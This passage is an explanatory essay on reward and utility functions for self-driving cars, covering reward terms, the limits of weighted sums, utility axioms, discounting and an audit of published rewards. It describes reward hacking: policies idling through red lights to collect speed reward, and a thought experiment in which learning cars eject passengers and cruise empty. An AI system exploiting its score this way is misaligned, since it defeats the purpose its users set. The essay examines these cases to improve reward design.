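# Reward functions for self-driving cars and the limits of a single objective

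## How a self-driving car is given an objective

The software in a self-driving car chooses the steering, braking and acceleration in place of a human driver. These choices often involve trade-offs. A gap in oncoming traffic may be wide enough to turn through but tight enough to frighten a passenger, and when a delivery van blocks the lane, the car must either wait or cross a solid line. Engineers usually settle such conflicts by writing a score for driving and having a computer search for the driving that scores highest. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the components of these scores into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. These goals can conflict, since a parked car, for example, is very safe but makes no progress.

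The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A *policy* is the car's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *reward function* gives a number to each moment of driving, and a *cost function* is the same thing with the sign reversed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one drive. Engineers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number just below one, so that the sum becomes

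return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₃ the reward three steps later. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, set γ at 0.997 for a simulated car. A reward 100 steps ahead then keeps about 74% of its value, and one 1,000 steps ahead about 5%. Since other road users are unpredictable, no policy guarantees a particular drive. Training therefore aims at the highest expected return, the average over all the drives a policy might produce.

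A *utility function* gives one number to a whole drive, so any two drives can be ranked. The return is a utility function that adds up the rewards from each moment. Other utility functions depend on the whole sequence. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its score is the time of the request minus the time of delivery, so a longer wait means a lower score.

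### Where the score enters

A score can act while the car drives, while engineers train it, or after the drive is over.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes in the next few seconds. While the car drives, the planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 four-second paths distilled from recorded driving. For each path, a neural network predicts whether the car would avoid causing a collision, whether it would stay on the drivable surface, how far it would get, and the product of these three. It also predicts how closely the path resembles human driving. The planner ranks the whole list and scores the best 256 again. A separate check lowers the scores of paths that leave the road or overlap a detected object, and the path with the highest final score goes to the controller. The score does not include comfort, so the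 ride can be rougher than a human's, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not include the colour of traffic lights, so the car can drive through a red one.

Before deployment, the policy trains by driving in a simulator. The reward function scores each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high returns become more frequent. In a guide to its training software, NVIDIA suggests starting with four terms: +1 for progress, −10 for any collision, −5 for leaving the road, and −0.01 for distance from a recorded human path. The robotaxi company Waymo also trains its driver in simulation. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions rewards and penalties but gives no formula.

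A score can also be used to grade a drive after it ends. Researchers commonly test their systems on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the open-source simulator CARLA. Its main formula multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to grade driving on safety, legality and smoothness, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

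Grades go wrong in the same ways as rewards. Bench2Drive also has a comfort grade, the share of one-second segments in which acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within limits, so a stationary car passes every segment. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that across eight driving models, the grade correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

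### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning doesn't need a score for good driving. Engineers collect examples of situations paired with human actions and, in the formulation of *Sequence of Expert* (2025), pick the policy that minimises the average mismatch between its action and the human's. They don't have to specify how much jolting is acceptable to save a minute, because the examples already reflect that trade-off. The method also scales with the supply of driving logs, which is why *DriveMLP* (2026) calls it the dominant approach.

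Its weakness shows where the logs are thin. Humans rarely crash, so the data hold few examples of escaping a crash, and a small error can carry the car into a position that no recorded driver was ever in. Reward alone has the opposite trouble. When Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy purely on a safety reward, it swerved and accelerated abruptly. They then combined the two, choosing the policy that maximises

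expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human's action

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward could stay crude: it was zero unless the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. With over 100,000 miles of human driving as data, the combination cut failures on the hardest scenarios by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. The other vehicles in those simulations replayed their recorded movements and could not react, which limits what the figure can prove about busy traffic.

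A common approach now is to train a driving policy by imitation first and then with a reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes reward-based training as a way to refine a policy that already drives competently. Lim and colleagues, for example, freeze an imitation-trained network of 48.3 million parameters, add about half a million new parameters, and train only those with a reward, penalising departures from the original policy.

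The car's success rate depends a good deal on what the reward measures at this stage. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a success rate of 78.1% in simulation with a reward computed on the planned path, and 94.4% with a reward computed on what the car actually did. The path-based reward was nearly insensitive to errors in speed. Making the first stretch of a human path one metre per second faster changed the score by less than 0.001 on average.

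### The usual terms

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. Its table of reward terms lists 72 papers for collision penalties, 59 for holding a desired speed, 38 for staying near the lane centre or planned path and 26 for reaching the goal. Comfort is usually represented by a penalty on steering (21 papers). Only four papers penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Seven have a term for infractions such as running a red light.

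The typical formulas below come from Abouelazm and colleagues' review, Li and colleagues' simulated car, *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), and *CaRL* by Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025).

| Objective | Typical term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −x at a crash and 0 otherwise, or −x × (speed² + 0.5) so that faster crashes cost more | Abouelazm and colleagues |
| Near-collision | a penalty once the time to collision falls below a threshold | Abouelazm and colleagues |
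| Progress | 1.0 × distance gained along the lane since the last step | Li and colleagues |
| Arrival | a bonus for completing the route | Li and colleagues |
| Speed | weight × speed ÷ speed limit | *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* |
| Jerk | a penalty proportional to jerk, from 2 m/s³ upwards | *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* |
| Lane keeping | −1.0 × distance from lane centre ÷ lane width | Li and colleagues |
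| Law | a factor below one while speeding; at a red-light offence the drive ends and the car loses 1 | Jaeger and colleagues |

Some of these terms rarely produce a reward. A policy early in training almost never reaches its destination, so a reward for arrival alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour they think will help, such as keeping to the lane centre. The reward function can then have many terms. The one in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives progress a weight of 50 and the goal 200, subtracts 500 for a collision, and includes terms for lane position, heading, sideways motion, a target speed and leaving the road.

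### Progress and arrival

Progress and arrival are different objectives. A progress term rewards a car for distance covered or for speed, and Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this can reward driving away from the destination. Measuring distance along the planned route fixes this problem but still leaves out *arrival reliability*, meaning how dependably the car completes a trip in reasonable time without getting stuck or needing help.

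Average route completion does not show how many trips a car finishes. A fleet that completes nine trips in ten and never leaves the kerb on the tenth averages 90%, but so does a fleet that stops 90% of the way through every trip and delivers nobody. A bonus for finishing a trip would distinguish the two fleets, which a reward per kilometre cannot do. In Delavari and colleagues' survey, only four papers penalise running out of time, and eleven end the simulated drive when the car has stood still or crawled for too long.

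Jaeger and colleagues met a related fault in a widely used CARLA reward. It paid the car for matching a desired speed, and the desired speed at a red light is zero. Some policies learned to sit through the short green phase and collect reward during the next long red. Their replacement is

reward = share of route completed in this step × penalty factors − terminal penalty

The car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, so it earns nothing by waiting. The new reward gives the car fewer hints, which made learning harder when each update used little simulated driving. Under those conditions, the new reward led to a driving score of 21, compared with 34 for the old one. With four times as much driving per update, the score rose to 38 with the new reward and fell to 2 with the old one.

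Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight planners also suggests that progress deserves attention. A planner's progress score predicted its Bench2Drive driving score (rank correlation 0.83) better than its collision score did (0.45). But all eight had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so there was little variation in those scores to use for prediction.

### The cars that drive empty

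Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how a sensible-looking score can miss the point of a car. A company deploys millions of adequate self-driving cars and lets them go on learning on real streets. Its score for a long sequence of driving is

R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c

with one term each for safety, usefulness and comfort. R_s is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. R_u is the average of −[v_ℓ − v]₊, where v_ℓ is the legal speed, v the actual speed, and the bracket counts only shortfalls. R_c is the average of minus the size of the jerk. The weights c_s, c_u and c_c are, by assumption, well balanced.

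One day all the cars stop. The puzzled passengers get out, and the cars then lock their doors and cruise the highway at exactly the speed limit.

None of the three reward terms can exceed zero. An empty car cruising steadily at the speed limit without accidents scores 0 on safety, 0 on usefulness (R_u) and very nearly 0 on comfort. A car doing its job has to stop for lights and pick-ups. If it averages three metres per second below the limit, its R_u is −3, and every stop adds jerk. It therefore scores lower than the empty car under any positive weights, so adjusting the weights cannot fix the problem. The initial standstill hardly lowers the empty car's score, because R_u is an average and ten minutes is only about one part in 4,300 of a month. The standstill could matter more under a discount factor that made next week's reward nearly worthless.

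The score does not include a term for carrying people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude more generally that a strong enough optimiser will find some unforeseen gap, however many obvious terms the designer adds. The story illustrates that claim but does not prove it. A reward for reaching destinations that customers choose would close this gap, and a human observer would notice the empty cars at once.

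### Two readings of "a single objective fails"

The complaint that a single objective fails can mean that a weighted sum with fixed weights fails. This is a claim about one way of combining objectives, though a very common one: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a weighted linear combination as the typical form of reward. The next section works through what such sums can and cannot express. Plenty of single scores have another form. Jaeger and colleagues multiply route completion by penalties. NAVSIM, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues analyse, grades a planned path by

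no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

where each item is itself a score between 0 and 1. If the first factor is zero, no amount of comfort or progress makes up for it. An objection to fixed weighted sums does not automatically reach a formula like this, which still yields one number.

The complaint can also be read as the much stronger claim that every utility function must fail, which the empty-car example does not establish. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves note that almost any reward becomes safe in principle if the designer subtracts a huge penalty from the reward for every sequence that conflicts with human interests. But people can recognise such sequences more easily than they can define them in code.

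If a finite set of drives can be put in a complete, consistent order from worst to best, with ties allowed, then numbering the places in that order gives a utility function. (Some orderings of infinitely many drives, including some strict priority orders, have no utility function.) To show that every utility function must fail for a finite set, a critic would have to find fault with the ordering itself, for instance by showing that some drives can't be compared, or that sound judgements about driving are circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

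## A left turn in numbers: what a weighted sum can and cannot express

In this invented example, a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. It can wait 60 seconds for the road to clear and turn with no risk. It can edge forward and take a medium gap, with a delay of 35 seconds and a risk of 6 collisions per million such turns. Or it can go at once, with no delay and a risk of 10 collisions per million. These numbers are tidier than those for any real junction.

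Suppose the designer scores each option with a weighted sum, where lower is better:

cost = a × delay + b × risk

Edging forward costs 35a + 6b. It beats waiting, which costs 60a, only if b is less than about 4.2 times a. It beats going, which costs 10b, only if b is more than 8.75 times a. No positive weights meet both conditions. When b is exactly 6 times a, waiting and going tie at 60a and edging costs 71a. At lower ratios the car goes, and at higher ones it waits. A designer who slowly turned up the weight on risk would see the car jump from one extreme to the other without ever taking the medium gap. (The same kind of equation, with staying parked as one of the options, gives a reward function's indifference point.)

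Yet edging forward is reasonable. It is quicker than waiting and safer than going, so neither alternative beats it on both counts. On a graph of risk against delay, a straight line from waiting to going passes through a risk of about 4.2 at 35 seconds. Edging has a risk of 6 at the same delay, which puts it above the line, so no choice of weights makes it the best option. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every count.

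A different formula, which still gives each option a single number, does select the medium gap. It divides delay by 60 and risk by 10, so that each runs from 0 to 1, and takes the larger of the two as the penalty. Waiting and going both have a penalty of 1. Edging, the medium-gap option, has a delay of 0.58 and a risk of 0.6, so its penalty is 0.6.

### A coin toss beats the middle option

If the car instead chooses at random, waiting 58% of the time and going 42% of the time, its average delay is 34.8 seconds and its average risk is 4.2, both lower than with edging. A fleet operator who cares only about the year's total delay and total collisions should prefer this random choice, and for that operator the weighted sum correctly excludes the medium gap. An operator would prefer edging only if they cared about how each trip goes, since the random choice never produces a 35-second turn, only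 a full minute's wait or a quick turn through traffic.

Under the larger-of-two rule, which option wins depends on when the designer averages. Scoring each trip and then averaging gives the coin a penalty of 1 and edging a penalty of 0.6, so edging wins. The coin narrowly wins, with a penalty of 0.58, if the designer averages delay and risk first. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example outside driving: someone may prefer a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5.

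An additive objective can still account for each trip. If long delays are disproportionately annoying, for example, the penalty could be delay² + 350 × risk.

| Option | Delay + 6 × risk | Larger of delay/60 and risk/10 | Delay² + 350 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 1 | 3,600 |
| Edge forward | 71 | 0.6 | 3,325 |
| Go at once | 60 | 1 | 3,500 |
| Coin toss, average over trips | 60 | 1 | 3,558 |

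Edging now beats every other option, including the coin, for any weight on risk between about 307 and 395. The last column is also a weighted sum, but of different terms. So whether weighted sums fail at this junction depends on which quantities the designer includes.

### What the utility axioms guarantee

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when a single number is enough for choices under risk. Their theory is about lotteries, meaning mixtures of outcomes with stated probabilities, like the coin toss. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to whole histories of behaviour, which here means whole drives. There are four axioms:

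- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better. A passenger who prefers edging to waiting must also prefer "heads edge, tails go" to "heads wait, tails go", whatever the weight of the coin.
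- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Under the squared-delay cost, a 36% chance of edging and a 64% chance of waiting is exactly as good as going at once.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

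Satisfying the four axioms doesn't guarantee that utility is a weighted sum of delay and risk, or that the preferences are good. A passenger who enjoyed collisions could satisfy all four.

Bowling and colleagues show that some sensible-looking engineering goals break these axioms, such as maximising one average while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the car making the left turn must minimise average delay while keeping average risk at or below 5. Edging breaks the limit, so waiting is better. Now suppose each option is replaced by an even chance of that option or waiting. The edging mixture has an average delay of 47.5 seconds and an average risk of 3, which is within the limit and quicker than always waiting. The preference has flipped, which violates independence. A limit of this kind may still be useful, but no utility function will reproduce the preferences behind it.

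### Strict priorities

Taken literally, "safety first" means that lower risk always wins and delay only breaks ties. This ranking violates continuity, which requires that when one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Suppose a car can wait 30 seconds with no risk, wait 60 seconds with no risk, or go at once with some risk. The 30-second wait is best and going at once is worst. A gamble between those two ranks below the 60-second wait if it includes even a one-in-a-billion chance of going at once, and above it if that chance is zero, so no probability makes them equal.

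*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner that drops the continuity axiom. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can still be represented numerically, but by a list of utilities rather than a single number. One compares the first entries, then the second if the first are tied, and so on, the way a dictionary orders words by their letters.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that, even without lotteries, no real-valued utility function can represent a ranking that puts risk strictly before delay if both can take any value on a continuous scale. Suppose such a function existed. At each level of risk, it would give a turn with no delay a higher number than a turn with a 60-second delay, and the numbers between them would form an interval. Intervals for different levels of risk could not overlap, because lower risk always wins. Every interval contains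 a fraction, so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

Rounding risk to whole units solves this problem when each option's outcome is certain. If delay never exceeds 60 seconds, delay + 61 × risk then ranks every option exactly as the strict priority does. But a 1% chance of facing one unit of risk adds only 0.61 to the expected cost, so the car would accept it to save a second, which the strict priority would forbid.

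Probably no one wants the strict version in a car. A car with strictly ranked objectives would wait an hour to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, and since all driving carries some risk, it would never set off. Practical systems built on ranked objectives need to define what counts as safe enough. With a threshold of 7, for example, waiting and edging both qualify at the junction, and the car chooses edging because it is faster.

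Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that the right threshold may be hard to know in advance, and that an objective drops from top priority to none as soon as it reaches the threshold. They also worry that strict rules with dozens of objectives would usually favor doing nothing, because almost any action makes at least one objective worse.

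One of their alternatives passes each objective x through the function 1 − e⁻ˣ and adds the results, which magnifies large losses. With x set to −delay/60 and −risk/10, waiting and going score −1.72 and edging scores −1.61, so the car takes the medium gap without any threshold. The choice of scale still matters a good deal. If the designer shrinks both inputs tenfold, the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range and edging loses again. (Homeostatic scores, which penalise departures from a target in either direction, are another way to bend a sum.)

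### Weights that change with the situation

With a = 1 and b = 7, the plain weighted sum is 60 for waiting, 77 for edging and 70 for going. The car takes the option with the lowest sum, so it waits. Then an ambulance pulls up behind. Each second of delay now also delays a patient, so the designer wants delay to count triple. The sums become 180 for waiting, 147 for edging and 70 for going, which makes going the lowest. Before the car moves, a ball rolls into the road it is about to enter, and a child may follow. The risks of edging and going quadruple, to 24 and 40, which raises their sums to 273 and 280. The sum for waiting is still 180, so the car waits.

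Only the ambulance changes the car's priorities, though people often describe both events that way. The ball changes the risk, and a fixed weight still works if the car can predict that a child may follow the ball. The ambulance changes how much each second matters, so no fixed value of *a* can be right both with and without it.

A single utility function can still handle the ambulance if the delay term depends on whether an ambulance is there. The practical difficulty is that the designer has to think of ambulances beforehand, along with school buses and passengers who are about to be sick. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that utility functions over long sequences of events can express far more than step-by-step rewards, but that many of them are intractable to compute or maximise, and that observed behaviour determines them less precisely.

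Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that context limits any single-objective account of behaviour. The brain's value signal for food is higher when an animal is hungry, so if the brain compares all rewards on a common scale, their relative values keep changing. This is a weak argument against utility functions in general, because a function can take hunger as an input, but it is a better reason to doubt that engineers can write the function down.

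### From whole drives to single moments

Training algorithms usually need a reward for each moment that depends only on the current situation and action. This requires more than a utility function over drives, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same moment to the start of two different drives may shrink the gap in value between them by some factor, called the discount, but may not reverse their order. Preferences have a matching step-by-step reward exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that much of the history of rewards has more to do with their computational usefulness than with what they can express.

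The squared-delay cost satisfies the first four axioms and fails the fifth. For a car that has just arrived at the junction, edging beats going by 175. If the car has already waited d seconds, the lead is 175 − 70d, which reaches zero at 2.5 seconds. After that, going beats edging, so the ranking of the same two options depends on how long the car has already waited.

The designer can fix this by adding a clock to what the car observes. The penalty can then be 1 for the first second of waiting, 3 for the next, 5 for the one after that and so on, which adds up to the square of the delay. In principle, any utility can be written as a sum in this way, by defining the reward at each moment as the change in the utility of the drive so far. But in general, the car then has to remember the whole drive.

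Skalse and Abate consider policy rankings built from several separate rewards. They prove that if a single reward on states and actions can reproduce such a ranking without extra memory, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards can reproduce it too. A single reward of this kind therefore cannot express strict priorities, rules that go by the worst average score, or limits on averages, except in degenerate cases.

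Despite their theorem, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is optimal under some reward. A designer who already knows that edging is right can simply reward the car for edging. Skalse and Abate nonetheless focus on the whole ranking of policies, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, and the reward has to compare imperfect ones correctly.

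Step-by-step rewards also handle consistency badly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. A driving version might be an unmarked private road with two stretches, on which a car may keep left throughout or keep right throughout, but not switch. The rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because both pairs contain the same four pieces. So the two consistent policies cannot each earn more than both inconsistent ones.

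Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward, or report that none exists, when the environment is finite and fully known. They further show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for a car, which must drive in many environments.

### Rewards a minute away

The discount factor creates a separate problem. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward 10 seconds away keeps 37% of its value, and one 60 seconds away keeps 0.24%.

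Suppose completing the turn at the junction earns 200, a collision subtracts 500, and there are no other terms. Without discounting, the car should wait, because waiting avoids the risk and delay carries no penalty. With the discount, completing the turn after a minute's wait is worth only 0.48 now, whereas going at once is worth almost the full 200. The discount factor therefore penalizes delay, although none of the weights do. It also reduces the weight of distant harm. A certain collision a minute from now subtracts only 1.2, so a slightly larger reward for progress now would outweigh it.

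The simplest remedy is a higher discount factor. At 0.9999, a reward a minute away keeps 94% of its value. The algorithm then has to identify which of many hundreds of actions led to an outcome, despite the unpredictable traffic in between, which tends to require more simulated driving.

Engineers can also lengthen the time steps. With one decision per second and γ = 0.99, a reward a minute away keeps 55% of its value. But a car that updates its decisions only once a second is slow to react to a ball in the road. A slow planner can choose manoeuvres while a fast controller handles steering and braking, though the two systems must then be kept consistent.

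Reward shaping gives the car feedback sooner after it acts. Abel and colleagues cite work by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on forms of shaping that leave the best policy unchanged. The standard form gives each situation a rating Φ and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward. Over a long drive these additions cancel, apart from the rating of the starting point, which the car cannot influence. The method is therefore safe, but it cannot correct short-sightedness. If the discounted return favours the hasty turn, this shaping only helps the car learn it faster. Other shaping terms can change the best policy, for better or worse.

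Finally, designers can drop the discount. They can total the rewards over one trip, but then they need a clear rule for when a trip ends, because a car that never finishes can accumulate an unlimited total. Or they can use the average reward per step over endless driving, but then no single collision affects the long-run average. The framework of Bowling and colleagues covers both options, along with discounts that vary from moment to moment. They cite an argument by Silviu Pitis that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational. A variable discount is more flexible, but the designer has to choose another set of numbers.

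### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a scalar reward (a single number) in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. They distinguish this from the older "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of their co-authors, that every goal can be represented as maximising expected cumulative reward. They still say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and aversion to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

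Vamplew and colleagues replied that vector rewards are more general. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also cover scalars, but not the reverse. They pointed to the limits of linear weighting and to strict rankings of objectives, which no scalar can represent.

There are also practical arguments for keeping the objectives separate. A self-driving car has to weigh travel time and energy against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. If it learns to predict each of these separately, its owner can change the trade-off without retraining it from scratch. The engineers who train it are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and whoever is responsible needs to see which trade-offs are available. After an accident, people can also use the separate predictions to see which trade-off led to the car's decision.

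Silver and colleagues' position is easier to defend mathematically than the impossibility theorems suggest. Their definition allows the environment's output to depend on the whole history, so a reward can include a clock or a running total and can therefore account for squared delay. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a system with one reward could develop several internal objectives, much as evolution, which selects for reproduction, produced animals with hunger and thirst, but they think it is more practical to build the objectives in directly.

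In an online exchange about Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a commenter objected that if a system computes a vector of values V and combines them with some function S, it is pursuing the single objective S(V), however complicated S is. The commenter still saw advantages in keeping V, because people can inspect it and can change S while the system is running. A co-author replied that their system combines the values when it chooses an action, not when it assigns rewards, and that the label was a matter of semantics.

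The commenter's objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine most of the practical case for vectors. Separate predictions are useful even if a perfect utility function exists, because nobody has that function and the first attempt at one will need correcting. The impossibility argument is much narrower. Of the rules Vamplew and colleagues name, only strict ranking cannot be reproduced by a single number, and few people would want to ride in a car that ranks its objectives strictly. Bowling and colleagues, who discuss a driverless taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, add that vector rewards gain their extra expressive power by violating at least one of the axioms, so anyone who wants that power should be ready to say which axiom they reject.

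The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is also little help to someone designing a left turn. Even if pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world produces intelligence, the designer still wouldn't know which reward produces acceptable driving.

### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects completeness, and her argument applies to every utility function, including those that are not sums. Goodman (2021) sets it out in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A passenger might find edging forward tense and waiting tedious, and judge neither better than the other. The two options are not equally good either, because then a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. A 59-second wait is better than a 60-second one, yet the passenger still doesn't think it better than edging forward. Chang calls such options "on a par". A utility function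 cannot represent this relation, since of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

The passenger may have trouble choosing for reasons other than uncertainty. Chang gives the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely by how they taste to the person choosing. Someone who has tried both may still be unable to decide, even if whipped cream is added to the pie. The example applies only partly to driving. Passengers have no such first-hand knowledge of the chance of a collision, so some of their hesitation is surely ignorance. Comparing a minute of boredom with a moment of fright is more like choosing between the desserts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and they suggest representations that allow for this, such as utilities that are intervals instead of points.

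An interval may describe the passenger better, but the car still has to act. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that a system unsure of the right trade-off should hand the decision to a person or shut down safely where it can. A car halfway across an oncoming lane can do neither. Chang thinks people can settle such cases by committing to one option, and Goodman argues that only people can make that commitment. If they are right, a manufacturer or regulator has to choose the trade-off between boredom and fright before the car reaches the junction, and no amount of data about passengers would show that one choice was correct.

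## An audit of nineteen published reward functions

A reward function can have a sensible form and still contain indefensible numbers. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, looked for such numbers in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen were all the papers they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and six came from respected venues that specialize in autonomous driving. The team arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 as "focus papers" and reconstructed their reward functions in full. They usually had to write to the original researchers, because only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

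The team applied eight checks. They counted failing some of them as a flaw in the reward function and failing others as a warning that calls for a closer look.

| Check | Driving example of a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver | Flaw |
| Wrong order of preference | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked | Flaw |
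| Wrong tolerance for risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even when crashes are very frequent | Flaw |
| Learnable loophole | The car drives in circles to collect reward for progress | Flaw |
| Missing attribute | The reward counts progress and ignores jerk, so the ride is rough | Flaw |
| Redundant attributes | A crash penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car | Warning |
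| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until one algorithm produces a good driver | Warning |
| Incomplete description | A paper gives the reward but omits the discount factor or time limit | Warning |

In their 2021 preprint, Knox, Allievi and colleagues treated an attribute missing from a reward function only as a warning. For the journal version, they drew up a provisional list of eight attributes: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. By their admittedly subjective judgement, all ten focus papers omitted at least one. They found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers who tune by trial and error notice and remove them.

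### Rewarding the method instead of the result

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping terms penalised, among other things, straying from the lane centre, steering away from straight ahead, and having the turn signal on. Each penalty encodes a rule of thumb that leads to bad driving in some situations. Knox and colleagues recommend instead that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

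Outcome terms can also discourage a good manoeuvre, as when a fuel penalty discourages accelerating out of danger. But if fuel and collisions both matter and have the right weights, any trade between them that raises the score also improves the driving. By contrast, a car that gives up some safety to stay closer to the lane centre may raise its score while driving worse. Whether a term is only a rule of thumb sometimes depends on where the car is. One paper rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is a rule of thumb in some US states and the law in others.

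Eight of the focus papers used shaping. None separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged, as the standard form described in the previous section does. One team did notice that its simulated racing cars failed to take the best line through bends, partly because the shaped reward held them to the middle of the track.

The danger of shaping is that the designer may see the car improve sooner and not notice that the best policy under the shaped reward is worse than the best policy under the original one. Keeping the two rewards in separate functions and plotting both during training would expose this.

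### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, the team compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. Nine of the ten focus papers allowed the comparison (in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible), and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return than staying parked.

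The CARLA simulator's original 2017 reward gives one point per metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the team estimated a return of 501 for the drive that crashes and 0 for the parked car. Total damage to the car deducts 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, has a larger crash penalty of 100 points. But every tenth of a second it also adds points equal to the car's speed in km/h, so a car travelling at 60 km/h regains those 100 points in about 0.17 seconds.

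Penalties for delay cause a similar problem. Suppose a permanent obstacle blocks the only lane. One 2019 reward in the audit subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a crash. Waiting out the 50-second time limit loses 50 points, so the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle at once. Abouelazm and colleagues use a blocked road like this to show how reasonable-looking progress terms can lead to a crash.

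A car trained on the original CARLA reward still has a reason to avoid crashes once it is moving, because a crash ends the drive and the car also loses what it would have earned on the rest of the route. A crash halfway along a one-kilometre route loses about 500 points of future progress. The parked-car comparison shows only that the reward would favour setting off even if every trip ended in a crash at the halfway point.

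### Calculating the indifference point

The remaining two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but a correct ranking says little about how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a reward gives +100 for arrival, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, and the route is 10 km long. All three outcomes are in the right order. By the continuity axiom, there is some probability of arriving, *p*, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

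100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 0

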